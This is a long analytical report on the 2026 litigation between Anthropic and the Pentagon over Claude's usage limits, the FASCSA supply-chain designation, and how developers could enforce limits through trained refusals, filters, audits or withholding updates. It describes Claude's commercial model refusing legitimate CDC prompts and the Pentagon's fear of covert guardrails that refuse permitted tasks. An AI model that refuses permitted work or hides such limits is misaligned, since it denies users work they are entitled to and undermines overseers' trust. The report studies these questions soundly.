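Trump separately ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

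### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but she again left the Department free to change suppliers lawfully.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found that it had shown all three. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum had repeatedly cited its public statements.

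The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the penalties came only after he refused to drop the limits. Lin was not persuaded, because the Department had accepted the same limits for two years and raised concerns about supply chain risk only after the disagreement became public.

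Lin also found that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. The government has that duty when it damages a company's reputation and also removes a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. Hesai had challenged its place on the Department's public list of "Chinese military companies". Under that decision, the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless there is a specific need for speed. Lin found no such need, because the Department controlled when it would install any future version of Claude.

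Lin held that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result, which suggested to Lin that the Department had found reasons for a decision it had already made.

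Lin also held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had imposed a sanction without legal authority when they carried out Trump's order. She rejected that claim against five others, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had taken final action. Anthropic still won its free speech and notice claims against those five, but it failed to show that the president had violated the separation of powers.

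### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. In the opinion, archived by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude presented a risk the law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The majority's reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Claude had declined some that government users wanted. The majority held that a developer who trains a model this way manipulates the product's design to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the definition depends on what the company does rather than why.

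Anthropic answered that it had no way to turn Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the Department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

The wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "adversary" in the 2010 definition and "any person" in the 2018 one. The newer definition also includes extracting data, which a company might do for ordinary commercial reasons.

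Henderson thought "manipulate" meant a subversive and deceptive act, because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse's summary appears to misstate her position by saying she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition, when she wrote that it did not.

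Her reading better explains why the law treats this as a security matter. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority mentioned that Claude will not help make biological weapons. If motive is irrelevant, any such refusal could count as denying a function. The secretary must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But the majority deferred to him on both findings and allowed him to make "a clean break" rather than study how each contractor used Claude.

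The majority's connection between the contract dispute and Claude's training was also rather weak. Anthropic's two limits for the Department existed only in its terms. The commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that a developer can build restrictions into a model, but not that Anthropic had built in these two.

The majority held that any mistake in giving notice was harmless. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, and Hegseth considered the company's reply before refusing on June 3 to change his decision. The majority also agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Department excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy.

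### Why both rulings can stand

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |
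| Did the Department properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes |

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Lin could not review the FASCSA designation because Congress had reserved that review for the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit did not review the section 3252 designation, the president's order or the contractor boycott. According to Bot Mutiny, its majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition. That definition covers hostile subversion, while FASCSA's covers manipulation by anyone, so a company that openly restricts its product can fall under FASCSA but not section 3252.

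The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Secretary Hegseth made both designations in the same week and on much the same grounds. The findings don't formally conflict, because a government can have different motives for different acts. But it would be odd if he had used section 3252 to punish speech and FASCSA to deal with a contract.

Hegseth's private threat on February 24 strongly supports the D.C. Circuit's account of the motive for the designations. He made designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term, not on whether Amodei stopped talking to the press. Lin's account is more convincing on the boycott and the government-wide ban, because an agency that only wanted suppliers without usage limits did not need to control whom those suppliers dealt with on unrelated work.

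The majority's position looks weaker on the question of notice. The Department kept using Claude for about seven months and was exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic on the day the company received its notice. The Department could probably have waited a week for a written reply.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments.

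The company says the majority's reading requires no evidence of hostility and so gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It says he avoided the notice Congress required by asserting urgency in a single sentence. It argues that the ruling gives an American company less protection than the same court's precedents give to foreign groups accused of terrorism. It cites Hegseth's own words and Lin's findings to support its free speech argument.

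Frazier (2026) supports the first argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although the record of Congress's debates points to a different kind of threat.

The full court had not announced by November 20 whether it would rehear the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

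The government appealed Lin's temporary order in the California case in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The FASCSA designation remains in force in the meantime.

### How much Anthropic could lose

Losing the Department as a customer would not have hurt Anthropic much. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic's prospectus reportedly puts government contracts at less than 1 percent of its revenue.

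The main danger to Anthropic was losing other customers. It told the district court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could expect in a year from the 2025 agreement. The company said more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the penalties. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, moved its Food and Drug Administration work to a rival model.

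The billions in losses were a forecast, and the losses Anthropic documented were much smaller. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this little weight because her March order had already blocked the harshest penalties. But that order did not cover the FASCSA designation, which stayed in force while the company grew. The growth is therefore fair evidence that the designation alone did not cripple Anthropic, though the company might have grown faster without it.

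The D.C. Circuit had made a similar judgment on April 8, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Department's AI purchases during a war.

How much each penalty hurts a company depends on who its customers are. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two developers each earn 100 a year.

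| | General developer | Defence specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to the Department | 1 | 60 |
| Sales to contractors for the Department's work | 4 | 25 |
| Other sales to those contractors | 15 | 5 |
| All other sales | 80 | 10 |
| **Lost if the Department stops buying** | **1** | **60** |
| **Lost under a FASCSA designation** | **5** | **85** |
| **Lost under a full boycott** | **20** | **90** |

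Lin's ruling against the boycott saves the general developer 15 of the 20 it would otherwise lose, but saves the specialist only 5 of 90. In practice, a designation may cost the general developer more than 5, because a contractor that cannot easily separate its military work from its other work may stop using the model in both.

### What the next developer has to consider

Neither court gave a developer the right to sell to the military on its own terms. Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits but did not hold that the Department had to accept them, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a national security penalty for refusing to remove them. As the law stands, a developer that signs an "all lawful uses" term and then criticises it in public has a better constitutional claim than one that refuses to sign. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to hold usage limits, because those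 limits are contract terms.

The majority's reading of FASCSA also makes refusal riskier for whichever company replaces Anthropic. Henderson described that company's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and said it added to contractors' uncertainty. Anthropic similarly warned that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

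The risk is greatest for developers like the specialist in the table. Such a company would probably have to sign, and its investors would probably insist on it. A large developer with mostly civilian customers can still afford to refuse, as long as the boycott stays unlawful and the developer's customers expect it to stay unlawful. Lin's order therefore matters more to that developer's decision than the D.C. Circuit's does, even though Lin's order did not return Claude to the Department.

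Delay also hurts the developer. Lin acted within four weeks, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on a designation that stayed in effect the whole time. By the end of September, the Department had moved, or was about to finish moving, its classified work to other models. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, it may not get that work back.

A developer can lower the risk of retaliation by refusing the "all lawful uses" term before it supplies anything. The Department then has no systems to remove the model from and less reason to punish the developer as a warning to others. The developer would also have no Department business to lose if it were designated. If it objects after the military depends on its model, it has more leverage at first, but the government will be angrier and have a stronger argument that military operations must not be interrupted.

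Anthropic also had some protection outside the courts, because the government wanted one of its models. In April, weeks after the designations, its executives met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun using it. Anthropic was offering some of this help for free, and nothing suggests that the Department had accepted the two limits. Still, a government finds it harder to shun a company completely when it badly wants that company's model, and few developers will have such a model when they refuse.

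## Whether a usage limit can be enforced after deployment

A developer can keep a usage limit in its contract and still be unable to check whether the customer obeys it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Department were purely contractual, and that the company could not see the Department's prompts, alter a deployed model, or shut it down. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

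The Department nevertheless argued that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. The two sides were partly talking about different copies of the model.

### The installed copy and the next one

The Department first said it feared Anthropic would interfere with the Claude models it already had. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still reported in May that the Pentagon thought the company might shut Claude off at any time.

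By summer the government's lawyers were arguing mainly about future versions of the models. At a July 30 hearing before Lin, which Parloff live-blogged in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), James Harlow argued for the government that the military needs the latest models and has to install a whole new one with each update, which gives Anthropic another chance to slip in a guardrail. The government's lawyers also said the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, in a passage quoted by NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

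Lin asked whether a drone maker could do the same thing by hiding a self-destruct component in one shipment. Harlow replied that AI is different even from ordinary software. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said that the government's change of argument was evidence of pretext and that every frontier developer has the same privileged access to its own models. Those are good reasons to doubt the Department's motives, but they don't remove the worry about updates.

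The D.C. Circuit's majority took that worry seriously in September. It replied to Anthropic's point about the kill switch that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). A model that was excellent in February 2026 would have been well behind its rivals by autumn. The Department would want its successor, and Anthropic decides how to train it.

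Both courts described the technology accurately. But the Department decides when to install a new version, as Lin pointed out, and it tests each one first. It had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any. If a hidden refusal occurred often enough to protect many people, realistic tests would probably expose it. One that occurred only in rare situations might go undetected, and a commander may worry most about such situations.

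### Refusals trained into the model

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy. Only training can stop a task on a classified server without human intervention, because it is built into the model.

A trained model can detect whatever appears in a request and any attached documents. This works well for some prohibitions. For example, a request for help making a nerve agent is usually recognisable from its content, whoever sends it.

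Anthropic's two limits are harder to enforce this way because they depend on facts outside the prompt. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to match 40,000 phone locations against a list of addresses. The analyst might be tracing a foreign spy network or recording who attended a protest in Ohio. Claude could tell the country from the coordinates, but not whether a court had approved the search. The analyst could also split the job, so that Claude cleans the data in one session, matches it in another and writes the profiles in a third. A model that labels a vehicle as a missile launcher cannot tell whether a person will check the label before a weapon fires, because that depends on the software around the model.

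A military customer objects to trained refusals because no commander can overrule one on the spot. Michael went further, telling CNBC that Claude has a "different policy preference" built in that could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. The body armour claim sounds far-fetched, though a model might conceivably refuse to tell a contractor how bullets penetrate armour plate.

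The best-documented case of such a problem is from 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin's order does not describe the prompts, but disease research can easily look like weapons research. A scientist designing a vaccine may ask which mutations would help a virus spread, which is much the same question someone designing a weapon would ask.

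The repair took some time. In an email from the negotiations with Michael, which began in December 2025, Anthropic called the problem "now almost resolved".

Harlow told Lin that the Department feared this situation, in which a guardrail blocks a permitted task while lives are at stake. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using a commercial model with commercial restrictions. A version made for the agency would presumably have refused less, so the episode is mostly an argument for choosing the right version and testing it on real work before relying on it. It also partly supports Harlow, because the CDC had to wait for its supplier to fix the problem, and a unit in combat could not wait.

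Moving a limit from the contract into the model's training makes it harder to ignore, but also gives the government a better case for excluding the developer. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on Claude's built-in restrictions when it upheld the designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

### Filters, and who runs them

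A real-time filter is a separate program that reads prompts or answers and scores how likely they are to break a rule. It can block a request or pass it to a person for review. If the developer can access the filter, they can update it without retraining the model.

When breaches are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more legitimate prompts than breaches. Suppose a command sends a million prompts a month, of which ten break the limit, and a filter catches 90 percent of breaches but wrongly flags one legitimate prompt in a thousand. Each month it will flag nine breaches and about 1,000 legitimate prompts. If it blocks everything it flags, it will stop that legitimate work too. If it only flags the prompts, someone with the right clearance has to read more than 1,000 secret prompts a month.

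A developer that sees the traffic to its model can block requests, as Anthropic does on its commercial service. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request. It later discovered that the researchers were using another company's platform to get around its regional restrictions, and that the platform automatically sent rejected prompts to a different AI model, so the researchers could carry on without Claude.

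On Claude Gov, Anthropic had given up nearly all of this. A conscientious commander could use the model's risk scores to find misuse, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

A developer can get much more control by hosting the model in its own cloud, or in another cloud where it runs the safeguards. It can then block a kind of request the day it learns of a problem, and may be able to cut off a customer. The military has reasons to dislike this. A broken connection or a bad update could disable the tool, and the developer could infer from the pattern of requests alone that an operation was coming. The developer would also actually have the kill switch that Michael accused Anthropic of having.

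The Department nevertheless accepted something like this from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" it operates, and that this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The Department may have been less worried because OpenAI had signed an "all lawful purposes" term and so had less reason to interfere with lawful work. Or OpenAI's control may be weaker than it sounds. The company does not say whether its filters block requests or only flag them, or whether its staff can read flagged requests.

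### Cleared staff and audits

An engineer who helps users set up a workflow will probably learn things a filter cannot detect, such as where the location data came from and whether anyone checks the targets. OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will work with the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", which could mean anything from reviewing sensitive projects to fixing bugs.

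A vendor's engineer with a security clearance can decline to build something, or raise concerns with a government lawyer or inspector general. But telling an uncleared chief executive about a secret operation could be a crime, so the company might employ someone who knows its usage limits have been breached and still be unable to act.

The military would have outsiders who work for another employer, and who may hold their own views, close to its operations. The argument over the Maduro raid suggests that their questions could be unwelcome. Harlow told Lin that no company executive has any business questioning how and why the military uses its technology, and that the prime contractor had grown concerned merely because the question was asked, in Parloff's paraphrase. On that view, an OpenAI researcher who asked what a target list was for would be causing a problem, even though asking is part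 of the job OpenAI describes.

Audit rights would let the developer, or somebody it trusts, check records afterwards. An audit can't stop a breach as it happens, but it can establish that one occurred and so justify ending the contract. Whether it finds a breach depends heavily on which records the auditor reads. In the example above, an auditor who read 10,000 of the month's million prompts at random would have about one chance in ten of seeing any of the ten breaches, while one who read only the 1,009 flagged prompts would find nine of them.

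Claude Gov's risk scores could have been used to check whether a usage limit was being followed. The Department will not show its logs to a supplier because they would reveal targets, sources and plans. But an auditor with a security clearance, from outside the chain of command, could read the high-scoring prompts and tell the developer only whether the limit had been followed. The Department might still object that this creates an inspectorate to enforce a private contract. The clauses OpenAI has published do not include a right to audit.

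### Withholding the next version

A developer that learns of a breach can refuse to supply its next model, even without access to the customer's network. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned with how Anthropic trains each new version, but the military's need for new versions also gives Anthropic leverage if it refuses to supply them. The ability to refuse was probably the strongest power Anthropic had after delivery.

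Refusing to supply newer models is also slow to take effect. The Department kept using Claude during a war for about seven months after the two sides fell out, so an installed copy can do a great deal of work before the lack of a successor matters. The refusal comes too late to prevent a single forbidden operation. It has more effect on a use that continues for years, such as surveillance, because the old model falls further behind its rivals. How much this matters depends on whether the Department can get a comparable model elsewhere.

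A developer can't detect breaches by withholding a new version, so without filters, staff or audits it may never have grounds to withhold one. If it did so on suspicion alone, it would confirm the Department's fear about depending on a company's goodwill. A contract could reduce this problem by naming the breaches that justify a refusal and requiring the developer to support the installed version for a fixed period.

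### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Anthropic's rivals all accepted some version of the lawful-use term in 2026, but the public knows far more about OpenAI's agreement than about the others. OpenAI has published several clauses, though not the full contract. For Google, the main source is an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site. For xAI, little is public beyond press accounts of the permission itself.

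| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly | All lawful purposes, reportedly |
| Stated limits | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent control of autonomous weapons, or of other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human | Reportedly not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | None reported |
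| Reference to existing law | Names the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Directive 3000.09 | Not public beyond the lawful-use term | Not public beyond the lawful-use term |
| Who controls safeguards | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must reportedly help adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
| Right to terminate | Yes, if the Department breaks the terms, by OpenAI's account | Not public | Not public |

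OpenAI announced three red lines on February 28: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The contract language it published that day was narrower. It bars the system from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so this clause could permit some weapons that Anthropic's limit would have excluded.

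OpenAI says its agreement closes that gap because it covers only cloud deployment. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning a computer in the field, such as one inside a drone. The cloud-only limit is a sensible precaution for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a distant data centre could pick the target and send the coordinates.

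The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's assurance that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its limits. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the phrase about cases where policy "requires human control" has no date. If the update Trump ordered in June removes a requirement for human control, the Department could argue that the limit now covers fewer cases, while the testing rules stay the same. The unpublished part of the contract may resolve this question.

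The March 2 amendment improved the surveillance terms. They now cover "commercially acquired" personal information, Amodei's main example of legal surveillance that ought to be off limits. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This may be the easiest of OpenAI's limits to enforce, since a company can check who has an account much more easily than what an account holder is doing. But intelligence analysts also work in ordinary military commands, which the exclusion does not cover.

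OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings support the second claim in Anthropic's case. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked to The Information. On the published evidence, Anthropic had the stricter promise, but OpenAI has a better way to check whether a promise is being kept, if it works as described.

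Outsiders cannot yet test whether a usage limit can be enforced after deployment. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but none of the published clauses grants this discretion or covers what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. The Department could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its control of the filter. Google's reported terms favour the government in that conflict, because Google must help change its filters and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A usage limit under those terms is closer to a statement of what the parties intend than to an enforceable restriction.

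OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Department broke the terms, "as with any contract". But suppliers often have weaker termination rights under federal contracts than under others, and may have to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI has not published its termination clause or said who would decide whether the Department had broken the terms.

### How Microsoft learned of a breach

Microsoft has cut off a military customer for breaking its terms, although the customer was foreign and the service was mostly data storage. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was keeping a vast store of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had run since 2022, and much of the data was in the Netherlands.

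Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employee protests, the company had said that a review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The recordings in this case, however, were reportedly on Microsoft's servers.

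After The Guardian's report, Microsoft ordered a new review with outside lawyers. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages but, because of the company's privacy commitments, did not open the customer's files. They found support for parts of the story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

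Microsoft could act because it ran the servers. It switched off particular services and kept the rest of its Israeli business, including cybersecurity work, so a supplier can enforce a limit without abandoning the customer. But it acted seven weeks after the newspaper report and about three years after the system started. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that report, so the surveillance could continue without Microsoft.

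Anthropic could not have done even this on the Department's classified networks, where it had no service to switch off and far fewer records to search. OpenAI may be better able to do so, but it sells to a government that can designate it a supply chain risk, which Israel could not do to Microsoft. OpenAI might also have to wait longer for a tip, because an American who described a classified surveillance programme to a reporter would risk prison.

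## Whether several suppliers remove the leverage

OpenAI would be easier to replace than Anthropic was, because the Department now has other models. Michael promised in May 2026 that the military would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Having several suppliers removes the leverage that comes from the difficulty of switching. A developer can still have leverage if its model is much better than the others, or if its rivals insist on the same limit.

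### Eight companies, fewer substitutes

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's press release named seven companies and that the Department added Oracle later that day. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the tiers for classified data, and allow "lawful operational use". The Department said it wanted an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

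The eight companies on the list offer fewer than eight substitutes for Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had taken over xAI, the developer of Grok) offer proprietary models that compete with it directly. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, although Microsoft and Amazon also make models. Nvidia makes chips and publishes the Nemotron models. It also backs the start-up Reflection, so the two are not fully independent.

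In an interview that Defense One carried, Oracle executive Rand Waldron told Nextgov/FCW that the Department wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Oracle has a commercial interest in such a plan because it sells the cloud services the plan requires, but Waldron's account matches what Michael said in March. According to MeriTalk, Michael wanted "ideally all options, and then maybe you narrow them over time". If the Department does narrow its options, some of the old dependence will return.

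GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, took longer to add suppliers. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Until the dispute, the Department had also planned to add Claude. The portal therefore depended on one company's models for more than three months after Michael's promise.

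ChatGPT joined only after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). By contrast, an unnamed official said the Department had integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). Updating an existing supplier's model can evidently be much faster than adding a new supplier, so an alternative helps the Department in a dispute mainly if the Department has already added it.

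### What a second supplier does to the bargaining

Suppose an agency uses model A, which would be worth 100 a year to it without a usage limit. Model B has no limit, costs the same and is worth 90. The table shows how much a limit can reduce A's value to the agency before the agency leaves, if it plans one year ahead. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Costliest limit A's developer can hold |
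|---|---|
| B is not installed, and switching costs 30 | 40 |
| B is installed and ready to use | 10 |
| B is installed but is worth only 60 | 40 |
| B's developer insists on the same limit | 100, when the agency would rather use neither |

Installing B removes the 30 that came from the switching cost but leaves the 10 that comes from A's higher quality. Michael told reporters in September that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. If he is right, a developer whose leverage depends on having the best model may be able to hold its usage limit only briefly.

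Lockheed Martin's experience fits the second row. The Inquirer reports that the company expected "minimal impacts" from the order to remove Anthropic's products, because it does not rely on one language model for any part of its work. Lockheed may have understated the impact, since it had good reason not to complain about its largest customer.

Different vendors' models can be better at different tasks. According to Breaking Defense, Michael said in March that Claude was "particularly" good at coding, that xAI was good with real-time content, and that Gemini benefited from Google's control of YouTube. An agency with all three can use each for the tasks it does best.

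A military with several suppliers can also use one model for whatever another model's developer forbids. Suppose Anthropic had kept its two limits and the Department had used Claude for everything else, while another model analysed Americans' location records. The surveillance limit would then hardly have affected the Department, and Anthropic might have kept it for years without protecting anyone from surveillance. Having several suppliers can therefore make a limit easier to keep but much less useful. The Department would not accept even that arrangement, because it objected on principle to suppliers setting limits.

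Having several models protects the Department less if it gets them all through one company. According to Stan, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that users building applications choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others. In Maven, they get those models through Palantir's software. If Palantir raised its price or refused a use, the Department could lose access to every model there. Palantir has shown little interest in restricting the military, so a higher price is the more realistic worry. A cloud company that hosted all the models would have similar power. Waldron said defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their services connect with one another, which should reduce this dependence.

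### The fighter-engine precedent

The Air Force once paid to create a second supplier for much the same reasons. In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney's F100, which tended to stall, was the only engine for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. Congress funded an alternative, which became General Electric's F110. According to Bolkcom (2006), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, the Department spent more than $376 million to develop the F110 and $600 million to make the F100 more reliable and competitive. From 1984, the two companies competed each year for shares of the Air Force's orders, in a contest known as the Great Engine War.

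GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the fiscal year 1985 order between two companies cost more than giving all of it to either one. But the Air Force expected to save money in later rounds and to get quicker responses from its contractors. General Electric also offered better warranty terms if the order was split.

Over the 1985–1990 competition, one company won 51 percent of the engines and the other won 49 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. The shares changed a lot from year to year. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* reports that Pratt & Whitney won the larger share for fiscal year 1990, its third year in a row.

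| Engines for fiscal 1990 | Pratt & Whitney | General Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70 | 39 |
| Increased performance | 68 | 54 |
| Total | 138 | 93 |

The Air Force kept General Electric as an alternative by still buying 40 percent of that year's engines from it after it lost, so the company could keep its factory running and bid again. The Department may have to do the same with AI. If nobody uses the second model, the integrator has little reason to keep its connections working, and users have little chance to learn what mistakes it makes.

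How much the competition saved is disputed. In *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO told Congress in 2007 that competitive engine programmes, including the F-16's, had shown financial benefits of up to 20 percent. Pratt & Whitney said there was "no evidence" that the F-16 competition had saved money. The company had an interest in saying so, because it was then trying to stop Congress from funding a rival to its F-35 engine. But GAO's figure depends on an estimate of what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival, which nobody could observe.

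The two investments totaled about $976 million. Ignoring inflation and interest, the Air Force would have recovered that amount by saving 10 percent on $9.8 billion of purchases, or 20 percent on $4.9 billion. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009), the Air Force wanted the competition mainly to get more reliable engines, and it got them.

The Department later refused to repeat this competition for the F-35's engine. GAO calculated that competition would pay for itself if it cut costs by about 12 percent. The Department's cost analysts put the required saving at 25 percent, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Department, put it at 40 percent if the competition covered only purchases. Congress provided about $2.5 billion for the second engine through fiscal year 2009, but the Department ended the programme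 in 2011.

A buyer in a hurry may also accept a single supplier. In 2020, when the Air Force chose General Electric's engine for a new version of the F-15, it warned that a competition would take two to three years. Aviation Week's *Possible New 'Engine War' Recasts Pratt As Champion Of Competition* reports that Pratt & Whitney, which had spent decades opposing second engines, protested the decision.

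A second AI supplier should cost the Department much less than a second engine supplier, because OpenAI and Google develop their models for civilian customers anyway. The Department pays for security approval, integration and testing. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) attributes the engine programmes' success partly to low technical risk, since both manufacturers were adapting existing engines. The rival AI models also already exist. But an engine stays in service for decades, while the Department has to test and install new AI models every few months to keep its alternatives useful.

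The engine precedent differs in a more important way, because neither engine maker tried to restrict which targets an F-16 could attack. Competition improved the engines because both companies wanted the orders and could win more of them by doing better work. An AI developer with a moral objection to a use can't satisfy the customer that way, so it has to give up the objection or lose the business.

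### Google in 2018 and SpaceX in 2025

Thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, the drone-footage programme. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

Google held to its limit by refusing the work, but other contractors continued it. Palantir became the main one, and later built Claude into its Maven Smart System. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in 2025 and then joined the classified agreements of May 2026. Its refusal may have delayed the programme, but it did not prevent the use its employees objected to.

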